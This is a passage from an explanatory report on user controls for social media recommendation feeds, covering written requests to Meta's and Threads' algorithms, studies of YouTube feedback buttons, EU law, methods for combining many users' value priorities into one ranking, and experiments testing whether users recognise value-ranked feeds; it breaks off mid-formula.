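Threads, Meta's text-based network, started with public requests. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes a post that begins "Dear Algo" and names what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. Public posts are poorly suited to sensitive requests, such as asking for fewer posts about an illness or a divorce. In June, Threads added a private version, "Your Algo". Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* reports that users can choose whether a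 private request lasts one, three or seven days.

TikTok's "Manage Topics" offers broad categories such as travel and current affairs, which Search Engine Land contrasts with Instagram's individual lists. TikTok also has keyword filters. YouTube has long relied on buttons attached to single videos, such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". X has long relied on a similar button, along with muted words, blocked accounts and followed topics.

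| Control | Input | Where it applies | Duration | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, "Interested" and "Not interested" | A press, then sometimes a written answer | The post and similar ones | Temporary | Ranking score rises or falls |
| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | Topics or a written request | Feed and Reels | Extra weight for new interests lasts a limited period | Recommendations change in the same session |
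| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | Topics added or removed | Feed, Reels and Explore | No end date given | Recommendations reflect the edited list |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | A public post | Threads feed | Three days | More or less of a topic |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | A private request | Threads feed | One, three or seven days | More or less of a topic |
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | Settings for broad categories | Recommendations | No end date given | A topic becomes more or less frequent but does not disappear |

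### Mostly topics

Meta's own examples of instructions are about podcasts, a live basketball game and a television series that the user hasn't caught up on. In *User Control*, a list of settings updated in March 2026, Meta describes both "Your Algorithm" and "Dear Algo" as ways to enter preferences for "interest topics". Mosseri wrote in June that topics were only the start, and that Instagram was working on requests for people, content types and "different moods or vibes", but he did not list values.

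The map of similar posts may be part of the reason. If it groups posts mainly by subject and appearance, it will place the cooking rota near recipes or neighbourhood notices, far from a post by somebody who spent the night in hospital with a friend. Both posts express caring, but there may be no cluster of caring posts for a language model to name.

One of Meta's examples starts from something like a value. A vegetarian can enter words such as "meat" and "steak" in a setting called Hidden Words, and Facebook will hide suggested posts with those words in their captions or hashtags. Like other keyword filters, this one would also hide a post captioned "Why I gave up meat" and show a photograph of a roast captioned "Sunday lunch".

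Facebook's new prompt accepts whole sentences, so a viewer can type "more people looking after each other, less showing off". Meta says language models can take in the interests, context and intent behind such a sentence. The company has not announced that Facebook scores posts for the values they express. Without such scores, Facebook probably turns the request into a list of topics, as Bonsai might.

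### How much a request counts

Meta combines written instructions with the signals it already uses. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for brands, notes that the company's announcement gives no formula for weighting the two. Without one, nobody outside Meta can tell whether an instruction has enough weight to change the order of the feed.

A user's written request needs some extra weight because other signals far outnumber it. When Facebook introduced its two buttons, Meta (2022) wrote that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples, while the buttons supply far fewer. If a user scrolls past 200 posts a day and each produces one viewing signal, a written request counted as one more signal would make up about 0.5% of that day's evidence and less than 0.02% of a month's. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports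 that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. Meta has not disclosed how much weight it adds, how long the period lasts, or what happens when a user removes a topic and then watches posts about it.

X publishes its weight for "not interested", but that weight applies to the prediction that a user will press the button. It doesn't show how much an actual press changes the predictions for later posts, which depends on X's prediction model, Phoenix. Meta's models also change often. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes both the models and their input signals as dynamic.

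Users would learn more from a measurement of what their instructions do. Instagram's randomised test of added interests is the best example so far, but it measured the effect only on the first day after an interest was added. A comparable figure for a month after an interest is removed would be more useful to somebody who wants less status-seeking in their feed.

### Asking for less and then watching it

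A user's request can easily conflict with their later behaviour. Suppose a viewer asks for fewer posts about promotions and other career news. With invented numbers, say the system had given these posts an interest score of 0.6, and a post needs at least 0.5 to reach the part of the feed she reads. Her request subtracts 0.4. But she still sees such posts on friends' profiles, and each time she lingers over one, the interest score rises by 0.05. Whether the posts return to the part of the feed she reads depends on how the system combines her request with her behaviour.

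| Rule | What happens to the score | When career posts return |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction always wins | The system ignores it for these posts | When she changes the instruction or its period ends |
| The instruction fades, halving every week | 0.2 at first, 0.4 after one week, 0.5 after two | After two weeks, even if she never looks at one |
| Behaviour can override the instruction | 0.2 at first, then 0.05 more with each look | After six looks |

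A system that used the last two rules together would bring the posts back once a week had passed and she had looked twice. She could not tell whether the request had expired, her own behaviour had outweighed it, or the platform had never acted on it properly.

The third rule can apply even if nobody chose it. If a platform adds a fixed penalty to a score that otherwise depends on behaviour, enough behaviour that raises the score will outweigh the penalty. Meta says it combines instructions with existing signals, which is consistent with such a system but also with others.

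Threads avoids a long conflict by ending every request within a week. This suits a request about a basketball game or a series the user hasn't watched yet, but someone who values caring expects to hold that value for longer. To keep her request in force, she would have to renew it 52 times a year if it lasts seven days, or 122 times if it lasts three.

A request may still affect the feed after it expires. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that the three-day limit could change and that what users engage with during a request has a lasting effect on the main algorithm. This probably favours requests for more of something. If a user asks for caring posts and likes several of them, the ranking can learn from those likes. But if a request for fewer boasts works, the user has few boasts to react to, so the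 ranking gets little new data that would keep them out of her feed after the three days.

### Removals that hold

Trattner (2026) argues in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that platforms should treat firm and soft requests differently. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, describes someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing items about the illness. As in the two-selves model, viewing time is weak evidence of what somebody wants.

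Trattner's main proposal is that an explicit pause or removal should stay in force for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't end it. The platform can adjust how it applies softer requests, such as "show less", based on the user's behaviour, as long as it makes this clear. Reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, so the interface should let users choose between them.

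He adds that a user should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, which a general reset doesn't allow. After a reset, Instagram starts basing recommendations on the user's interactions again, so it could infer an interest the user had rejected. He also says platforms should explain what will replace the suspended recommendations. Someone who pauses recommended disaster videos may still want to see the local newspaper they follow and to find its disaster coverage through search.

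The proposal works best when people can agree on whether a post belongs to the excluded category. Removing posts about one illness will misclassify some borderline posts. Removing "status-seeking" posts would misclassify many more, since human readers saw only a little achievement in the posts that GPT-4o scored highly for achievement. A firm rule would leave those mistakes uncorrected for the whole period.

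Treating values as softer requests would give a considered priority less protection than a dislike of a television series. A platform could instead guarantee for six months that no more than one post in twenty would be strongly status-seeking. The viewer's behaviour could still influence which caring posts she sees and whose successes fill the remaining places. Unlike a fixed penalty in the ranking score, the limit would hold however long she spent looking at status-seeking posts.

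### When behaviour should revise a request

There are good reasons not to make every request permanent, since people's wishes change and most people rarely return to their settings. A woman who asks for no posts about babies after a miscarriage may want them two years later, when she is expecting a child, but a permanent instruction would still hide them.

A request can also be inaccurate from the start. Someone tired of transfer gossip may ask for less football and then read every match report. Her reading shows that "football" was too broad a word, and a system that learned from what she read would follow her meaning better than one that hid the reports.

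Both examples involve behaviour that takes some intent. Searching for prams, following a football club and opening one report after another are better evidence that a user's wishes have changed than a pause in scrolling. The platforms' own experts drew a similar distinction when they ranked signals by how well they predict long-term use. A reasonable rule would let deliberate actions revise a soft request, but let passive viewing revise it only slowly, if at all.

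For firmer requests, the platform can ask the user whether they still apply. Facebook already has follow-up questions, so it could show a message such as "In March you asked for fewer career posts. You've opened nine since. Keep this request?" Wrongly dropping a request can do more harm than wrongly keeping one. If Facebook keeps hiding football reports after a user wants them back, she misses some reading that she can find elsewhere. If it concludes from one search for a friend's baby present that a bereaved user wants baby posts again, it could hurt her badly.

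### Tests of the buttons

The largest independent test of such controls was of YouTube in 2022. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky analysed data from more than 20,000 volunteers for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. A browser extension added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Each volunteer was randomly assigned to a group in which pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none. The researchers then used a model trained on human judgements to count later recommendations that resembled the rejected video. The table compares each kind of feedback with sending none.

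| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 89 |

The most effective button applies to a specific account, which a system can identify exactly. The "Not interested" button had the least effect, and YouTube has to infer what the user objected to.

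Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They used automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a video.

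One study measured recommendations of videos similar to a rejected one, and the other measured recommendations across a whole topic. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and stopped seeking out the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as they normally did. Plausibly, the button works when the user's other behaviour supports it and is much less effective when it doesn't, but neither study tested this directly. Effort is also part of the difference, since few people would reject a topic dozens of times. Some don't know they can, and in a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of 300 American YouTube users didn't know that "Not interested" existed.

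Both tests predate controls that use language models. There seems to be no independent measurement yet of how well Facebook's prompt or the Threads requests work, so the recent numbers come from Meta's own study of Instagram. The yearly audits that European law requires of the largest platforms could supply more data, but Trattner points to a debate about whether they test for actual changes in recommendations. He proposes checking whether an excluded topic comes back before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because topics rise and fall without any request. If posts about a football tournament drop by half for everyone in the week after the final, a user who asked for fewer of them may wrongly credit the control.

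Instagram, at least, seems to want more people to find its "Your Algorithm" control. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) describes prototypes that open the control when a user pulls down the feed or swipes up on a video. It also reports that users still ask for a simpler, chronological feed of the people they follow.

### What European law requires

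The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, covers recommender systems chiefly in Articles 27 and 38. Article 27 requires online platforms run by all but the smallest companies to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change or influence those parameters. They must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms that offer several options for ordering content must let users choose and change their preferred one at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the ordered content.

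Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option, such as a chronological feed of followed accounts, that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things like a person's interests or behaviour.

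Neither article requires a platform to accept a request for more caring, give it a particular weight or keep it in force. The closest requirement is the duty to explain the relative importance of the main parameters, but a platform can meet it by giving reasons without numerical weights. Article 27 also requires platforms to describe any options users have for influencing those parameters, but a platform that offers none could meet this requirement without describing any.

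The law can still affect how long a choice lasts. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had been returning people to the default feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Meta said it would appeal. The order concerned a choice between whole feeds, which is much easier to check than a request to see less status-seeking.

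The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further by recommending that minors be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. They also advise platforms to give minors' explicit signals priority over behavioural ones, a conflict that Meta's announcements leave unresolved. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors. Trattner would give adults' feedback lasting effects too, possibly through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission is still preparing and that may also cover unfair personalisation.

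## Setting one ranking objective from many users' priorities

Rules that protect a user's instructions don't help people who never give any. Most users leave their settings alone, so a platform has to choose a default feed for them. A community that publishes one feed for all its members also needs a shared ranking rule, as does a platform that wants to limit how far people can filter what they see. In each case, whoever runs the system must either choose the ranking weights themselves or derive them from the priorities of people who disagree.

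### Three users and two values

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a feed that has one weight for caring and one for achievement. Of its four posts, the cooking rota scores 5 for caring, the promotion scores 6 for achievement, the boastful fundraiser scores 4 for both, and the bus timetable scores 0 for both.

| User | Caring | Achievement | Order the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −0.5 | Rota, fundraiser, timetable, promotion |
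| Ben | −0.5 | 1 | Promotion, fundraiser, timetable, rota |
| Cleo | −0.25 | −0.25 | Timetable, rota, promotion, fundraiser |

Averaging gives both values a weight of about 0.08, so the shared order is fundraiser, promotion, rota, timetable. Nobody wanted the fundraiser first, and the order is the exact reverse of Cleo's. Ana's and Ben's opposite wishes partly cancel out, leaving a slight preference for both values together that none of the three has.

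Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Cleo had set both sliders to −1, her personal feed would have been the same, because only the ratio between her weights affects it. But the average would have become −0.17 for both values, and the shared feed would have switched to her order.

Taking the median of each weight removes that incentive for Cleo. The median is −0.25 for both values, which produces her preferred order whether or not she exaggerates. But the median treats each value separately. Two of the three users want less caring and two want less achievement, so it demotes both, and the bus timetable comes first even though Ana and Ben each want more of something.

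The three could instead vote on whole ranking rules. Suppose each prefers the rule that puts the most pairs of posts in the order they want. Of the six possible pairs, Ana agrees with Cleo on three and with Ben on one. Ben agrees with Cleo on two and with Ana on one. Cleo's rule therefore beats each of the others by two votes to one. The result is the same as the median's, but here people have compared complete feeds. On a large platform, someone would have to choose which rules go on the ballot and would have a lot of influence over the result.

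Deliberation can change the options themselves. If the three talked, Ana and Cleo might discover they both object to boasting rather than to success, and Ben might say he mainly likes reading about how people got good at something. They could then agree to promote plain accounts of hard work and demote boasts. They couldn't express that agreement by adjusting the two weights, so they would need to change the value list.

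### When the same group always loses

Suppose that 60% of users set caring to 1 and achievement to −1, and the other 40% do the reverse. The average weights are 0.2 for caring and −0.2 for achievement, which rank posts in exactly the majority's order, so every day the feed orders every pair of posts against the minority's preferences.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a fairer way to choose fixed weights. They treat each person's weights as an arrow whose direction determines the order of posts. Their rule, the angular mean, picks the direction *θ* that minimises

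$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, \angle(\theta, \theta_i)^2$$

where *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the direction that group *i* wants, *α<sub>i</sub>* is the group's share of the population, and ∠ is the angle between the two directions. The majority's and minority's arrows are 180° apart, so the best compromise is 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If posts are spread evenly in all directions, the shared order then agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that under this condition every group gets at least its proportional share of agreement, however many groups there are.

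But two different directions fit this description. One promotes both values, with weights of 0.89 for caring and 0.45 for achievement. The other demotes both, with weights of −0.45 and −0.89. Every user wanted one value promoted and the other demoted, so a rule that is fair on average can still produce a feed that nobody requested. Value scores are also far from evenly spread, since they are never negative and most are 0. The angular mean held up in tests with some other distributions, but the researchers did not test it on social media posts.

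The researchers tested the approach on people's priorities for allocating kidneys, distributing donated food and resolving dilemmas about self-driving cars. People broadly agreed, and all the methods gave everyone far more than a proportional share of agreement. The researchers then kept only the two features on which people's weights varied most. In the table, 1 means the worst-off person got exactly a proportional share.

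| Method | Food | Kidneys | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Geometric median | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Angular mean | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Borda count for each batch | 1.7 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 5.7 | 76 | 30 |

A proportional share is a low standard. With 404 people in the kidney data, it is about 0.25% of pairs, so even a score of 11, or 11 times that share, means the worst-off person agreed with the ranking on less than 3% of pairs. Proportional Sequential Borda raised this to about 19%. It fills the list one place at a time and reduces the influence of people who have already got what they wanted. But it has no fixed weights, so a platform could not publish a simple list of how much each value counts.

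The choice of method matters most for values that divide people. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiment, users of the full library split almost evenly over whether to promote or demote "a world at peace", so designers of a shared feed would have to deal with this disagreement from the start.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

The most complete trial of a collectively built ranking rule involved 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff chose the recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) spent a year helping donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and staff design a rule for ranking recipients.

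Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since their last donation. A program inferred from the answers how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could then write their own scoring rule for the same factors. Fifteen of the original 23 people completed all the individual sessions and compared their two models on 50 new pairs. Ten chose the inferred model and five chose the one they had written.

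The two methods could bring out different priorities in the same person. One staff member emphasised income and poverty when she wrote rules, but travel time when she chose between recipients. She kept the model inferred from her choices because she thought it reflected what was important in practice. Another participant kept his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his choices and the inferred model predicted 90%. He believed policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A feed could let users choose between a stated and an inferred model when their stated and revealed preferences conflict.

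For every donation, each person's model ranks the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought the groups should have unequal power. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A staff member then sees the top twelve recipients, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final decision.

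*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation in which a voting method allocated 1,760 past donations. The half of recipients who received least got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's decisions. A random choice would have spread the food even more evenly, so this result alone is weak evidence for the voting method. More impressively, the method sent food to poorer areas while cutting the median journey from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

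A platform could recruit a sample of users, build a model for each, and have the models vote on posts for the default feed. This would take little computation, since a thousand models scoring 2,000 posts would need two million weighted sums. Deciding who gets a vote would be harder. In the food donation study, the people who ate the food had no vote, although staff from recipient organisations spoke for them. A feed also affects people who write posts and people whom posts are about. Participants in the study gave the donation service's own staff the largest share of the vote, 46%, because they knew the whole operation, but users may not want to give that much to a company that sells advertising.

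Showing people one another's models can also damage trust. One volunteer thought the collective rule was fair but trusted the organisation less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and income. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for public budgeting, gives each participant a receipt showing how their virtual budget was spent. A similar receipt for a feed could show users how their votes changed the default.

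### Values that depend on context

A single weight assumes that someone wants the same amount of a value in every situation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) reject averages and medians partly for this reason. They argue that people in different circumstances need different values. They also argue that people learn, so a midpoint discards the insights of those who have learned most.

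Their alternative is the moral graph, which they designed for chatbots. GPT-4 interviews participants about what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. If someone replies with a slogan, GPT-4 asks about a choice they have made and what they paid attention to when making it. The answers become a "values card", a short list of things to look for. "Honesty", for instance, can produce one card about the strength of evidence and another about choosing words that the listener won't misunderstand.

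Participants then read stories in which a person moves from one card's value to another's in a particular context, and judge whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second. The PageRank algorithm then finds the winning cards, giving more weight to arrows from cards that rank highly themselves.

In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, participants typically took 15 minutes to complete the process, and together they produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The values of people with relevant experience could rise to the top without anyone naming experts. On abortion, women who had considered having one most often produced the card "Informed Autonomy". That card rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89%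 thought its position was fair.

The agreement may partly reflect how persuasive the stories were. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the result.

For feeds, cards could capture wishes that sliders miss. The participant who valued nature but not Twitter's arguments about it could have one card for wildlife and another for political disputes. But the graph only shows which value should guide a situation, and a feed also needs to know how many posts should express it. Wisdom is also an awkward standard for leisure reading, because Ben might agree that caring is wiser than ambition and still want to read about promotions.

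### Ballots and citizens' panels

A quicker option is to ask everyone one question a day. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "daily algorithm ballot". Users might choose "local news" over "viral posts" at breakfast, and by midday a banner would announce the adjustments for their region, such as 30% more local news and 20% fewer viral posts. These adjustments would last until the next morning and be applied on top of each person's own follows and interests.

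The short duration limits the damage from a bad result. But nobody has tested the idea, and the proposal has no formula for turning votes into percentages. A vote for local news, like a request for "more caring", doesn't specify how much more the user wants. Cheng and colleagues also expect attempts at manipulation and low turnout. If 3% of users voted, for example, enthusiasts would set the feed for everyone else.

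Citizens' assemblies involve far fewer people but take much more of each person's time. The Tyee (2026) describes a Canadian assembly on harmful speech and false information online, in which 42 randomly selected people spent more than 40 hours learning and deliberating. They agreed on 43 recommendations and concluded, among other things, that social media companies owe users a duty of care and should answer to a federal Digital Safety Commission. The Behavioural Insights Team found pilot assemblies for Meta promising and suggested that deliberation could complement decisions by executives, oversight boards and regulators.

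An assembly can agree on principles, but a principle like "the feed should be more respectful" doesn't specify a ranking weight. The organizers could show members several complete feeds, each made with different weights, and let them choose after discussion. Most people can compare two lists of 20 posts more easily than two lists of 19 weights.

### Limits on personal control

Shared decisions could also limit how individuals set their own sliders. The usual argument for such limits is that people who sort posts by their own values may end up in a filter bubble, where they rarely see other values or opinions. The Twitter audit gives some support for this, since its simulated feed based on stated preferences dropped many posts from the other political side.

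The evidence from value-based feeds is more reassuring. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' slider experiment, even conservation became stronger on average (by 1.31) in the feeds people re-ranked, although its opposite, openness to change, rose much more (by 3.83). But these are averages from single sessions, and an individual user could still rank posts expressing a value too low to be seen.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore suggest a cap on how far users can change a value's prevalence, based on its distribution across the population. Suppose the allowed range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which for posts that strongly express tradition is 2% to 12% of the feed. A user who set tradition to −1 would still see one such post in fifty, and a user who set it to 1 would see at most six in fifty.

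The cap's effect depends on which feeds the platform uses to calculate the percentiles. If it uses ordinary engagement feeds, the cap keeps every feed close to the mix of values that engagement produced. If it recalculates the range from capped feeds, the range can shrink but never widen, because no capped feed can fall outside it. The cap also does little to ensure that users see rare values. For example, if more than 10% of users see no posts that express humility, the minimum for humility is zero.

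Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee that exposure to opposing views will be useful, either. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which such exposure, especially to strangers' views, sometimes deepened divisions. They suggest introducing people to different views through friends of friends.

Bridging could help choose which posts fill the minimum. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest looking for posts that express values the user has turned down but that people in general appreciate. Suppose 90% of people who favour tradition like a post about a village festival, but only 30% of other people do. Another post appeals to 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. The festival post has the higher average, but a bridging rule that uses the lower of the two figures picks the other post. Klingefjord and colleagues object that bridging often favours vague statements. Among statements for guiding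 a chatbot, it favoured ones like "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." In a feed, the equivalent might be a steady supply of inoffensive posts, such as pictures of sleeping puppies.

### Whose values the limits serve

Any cap imposes somebody's values, because somebody has to choose the percentiles and which values to protect. A range based on the population also treats what is common as reasonable. Pleasure is common in X's feeds, so a minimum for it could force food posts on a user recovering from an eating disorder. Filters for such cases would have to override the cap.

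Some groups also have good reasons to keep their feeds narrow. Bernstein and colleagues discuss the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalised groups lack equal access to public debate and need their own spaces to find a voice. A cap that brought competing values into those spaces could make them less useful. Letting users control their feeds without limits avoids this problem, but the designers' default would still determine what most people see.

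Value ranking also gives owners and governments a new way to promote their own values. Suppose an owner secretly adds 0.5 to everyone's weight for tradition. A post with the maximum tradition score gains 3 points, more than half of what the cooking rota gets from a caring weight of 1. Users would struggle to notice, because the owner hasn't removed any posts or moved anyone's sliders. A government could press for a high minimum for "societal security" and a definition that counts praise for the police but not criticism of them.

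Jahanbakhsh and colleagues name this risk, but their proposed cap restrains users rather than owners. Bernstein and colleagues worry about a single chief executive setting the values for a whole platform. They see an advantage in making values explicit, because civil society, researchers and users could then debate which values to include and how much they should count. This would require platforms to publish the default weights, the caps and the classifier's definitions. Outsiders would also need access to real feeds to check that platforms use the published settings. Even then, they could show what an owner had chosen but would have no power to change it.

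### Who writes the value list

Overlapping values count more than once, so a list with three near-synonyms for caring and one word for achievement favours caring before anyone sets a weight. Defining the values therefore affects the ranking, just as setting the weights does.

Bernstein and colleagues would give much of this power to social scientists, through a large repository of tested measures that any platform could use. Alexandria's library also started from academic lists, but Kolluri and colleagues don't claim these lists are the best, and they designed the library so others can extend it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest adding values that individuals and communities have identified from their own experience.

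A community that wanted to add "mutual aid", for example, could write a definition, have a language model score posts for it, and check those scores against its members' ratings. These ratings would be especially important because outsiders may not recognise how a group expresses its values. Community values could also fill gaps in the library, such as queerness, which users looked for and did not find.

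However, Alexandria merges overlapping values, so it might merge "mutual aid" into "care, compassion, empathy", even if the community uses the term for an exchange between equals rather than kindness to someone in need.

If a platform accepted every proposed value, a group could submit several versions of its favourite to multiply its influence, or define "tradition" so that it penalised posts by a minority. Somebody therefore has to review new values and hear objections. Cheng and colleagues describe a system without a single reviewer for everyone, in which communities publish their own feeds with a statement of their values and other users choose which to subscribe to. Groups with incompatible definitions of caring could then each use their own, but the platform would still have to choose a definition for users who don't subscribe to any feed.

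## Testing whether the feed reflects what the user asked for

A feed can fail to follow the chosen values and weights, no matter who chose them. A classifier can misclassify posts, a slider setting may not match what the user wants, and few of the available posts may fit those values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore tested the finished feed by measuring recognisability, which is how often users can tell, without labels, which of two feeds follows their chosen values.

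### Picking the right feed out of two

The first experiment took place in March 2025 with 141 American users of X. Each person did four trials, one for each of four values that they held strongly according to the questionnaire. For each trial, a browser extension collected a fresh batch of up to about 270 posts from the person's "For You" feed. The researchers made two feeds from the batch. One contained the first twenty posts in X's order, and the other the twenty posts with the highest scores for the value.

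The two feeds appeared side by side as "Feed A" and "Feed B", in random positions. The participant read a definition of a value, such as caring, and chose the feed with more content reflecting it. The comparison was blinded, so participants didn't know which feed the researchers had built and couldn't choose it just to please them. Four correct answers earned a 50-cent bonus, which gave participants a reason to look carefully.

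People picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of the 564 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fifty-two people answered correctly all four times, whereas guessing would produce about nine. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they recognised the value-ranked feed in about 52% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

The results varied widely between values.

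| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100.0% |
| Rule conformity | 16 | 93.8% |
| Preservation of nature | 10 | 90.0% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Universal concern | 55 | 89.1% |
| Humility | 15 | 86.7% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% |
| Tradition | 17 | 82.4% |
| Tolerance | 11 | 81.8% |
| Face | 20 | 80.0% |
| Dependability | 29 | 79.3% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
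| Personal security | 36 | 69.4% |
| Hedonism | 39 | 69.2% |
| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% |
| Resources | 8 | 62.5% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% |

The paper's text gives preservation of nature a score of 100%, but its detailed figures give 90.0%. Only dominance scores 100% in those figures, and it had just four trials, so a guesser would have a one in sixteen chance of getting them all right. The results for stimulation, resources and interpersonal conformity are compatible with guessing.

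Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the spread. Most people understand "caring" more readily than "self-directed actions". X's feed is already rich in novelty and pleasure, so a feed ranked by those values looks less different from it.

The result for humility is harder to explain. People recognised the humility-ranked feed in 13 of 15 trials, yet in the classifier tests readers saw hardly any more humility in the posts that GPT-4o had scored highly for it. With so few trials, the recognition result could be luck, or participants could have used another cue. If any value-ranked feed looks more earnest than X's own, a person could choose the earnest one without seeing humility in it. Comparing a feed ranked by humility with one ranked by tradition would make that cue much less useful.

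### When users set several values

In the second experiment, in July 2025, the researchers applied 250 people's slider settings to new batches of posts. In each of four trials, they asked each person which of two unlabelled feeds followed their settings. Because the posts were new, people could not answer by remembering the feed they had just made.

The next table includes a smaller follow-up with 69 people, in which the alternative was the same posts in random order rather than X's order. The last column again assumes that people guessed whenever they couldn't tell.

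| Sliders | Compared with | Correct | Estimated true recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | X's order | 63.4% | 27% |
| Changed one | X's order | 72.6% | 45% |
| Changed more than one | X's order | 61.5% | 23% |
| Could change all 19 | X's order | 61.0% | 22% |
| Could change one | Random shuffle | 71.1% | 42% |
| Could change all 19 | Random shuffle | 69.4% | 39% |

Changing a second slider seems to make the feed much harder to recognise, but changing more sliders adds little further difficulty. The evidence for the drop is moderate. In the main analysis, recognisability did not fall significantly with the number of sliders changed (p = 0.14). The difference between one slider and several was significant (p = 0.02), but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested for it only after seeing the pattern. But a pilot with 150 people had shown a similar drop. The result also held when the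 researchers compared people by how many sliders they were randomly allowed to move, instead of how many they chose to move.

When the comparison is X's order, people might spot the familiar or viral posts at the top of their usual feed and choose the other feed by elimination. A random shuffle removes that clue, and people were no worse at recognising the feed ranked by their values.

People with all 19 sliders could tell their feed from the shuffle even more often than from X's order, by about eight points. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's order may already reflect users' values a little, which would make it harder to distinguish. With 47 people in one group and 37 in the other, the gap could easily be chance.

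### Recognising a feed and wanting it

These experiments show that the order of posts at least partly reflects what the user asked for through the questionnaire or sliders. That is an achievement, because a failure at any step in the process could have reduced the results to 50%. But when users set several sliders, as most people probably would, the estimated rate of true recognition is only about one trial in four.

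A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Suppose the viewer who wants more caring and less status-seeking picks X's feed by mistake. The classifier may have missed the cooking rota, the batch may have contained no caring posts, or she may have forgotten what she set. It is also harder to see that a feed has less of something. She would have to notice that posts about corner offices were missing, and twenty posts in X's order might not have included one either.

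Participants also never said which feed they would rather read. The viewer could correctly identify a feed of twenty posts about hospital visits and bereavements as the caring one, then go back to X's feed because she wants some football too. If she wanted four caring posts in twenty, a feed with four would match her request better than a feed with twenty, but the feed with twenty would be easier to recognise. Tuning a ranking for recognisability would therefore push it towards extremes.

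Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that recognisability doesn't capture every form of alignment and that single sessions can't predict long-term use. They call for a longer study of whether and when people would choose value-based feeds over engagement-based ones.

### Why a correlation near zero says little

The researchers also measured how closely the value-ranked feeds followed X's order, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

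$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of posts in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

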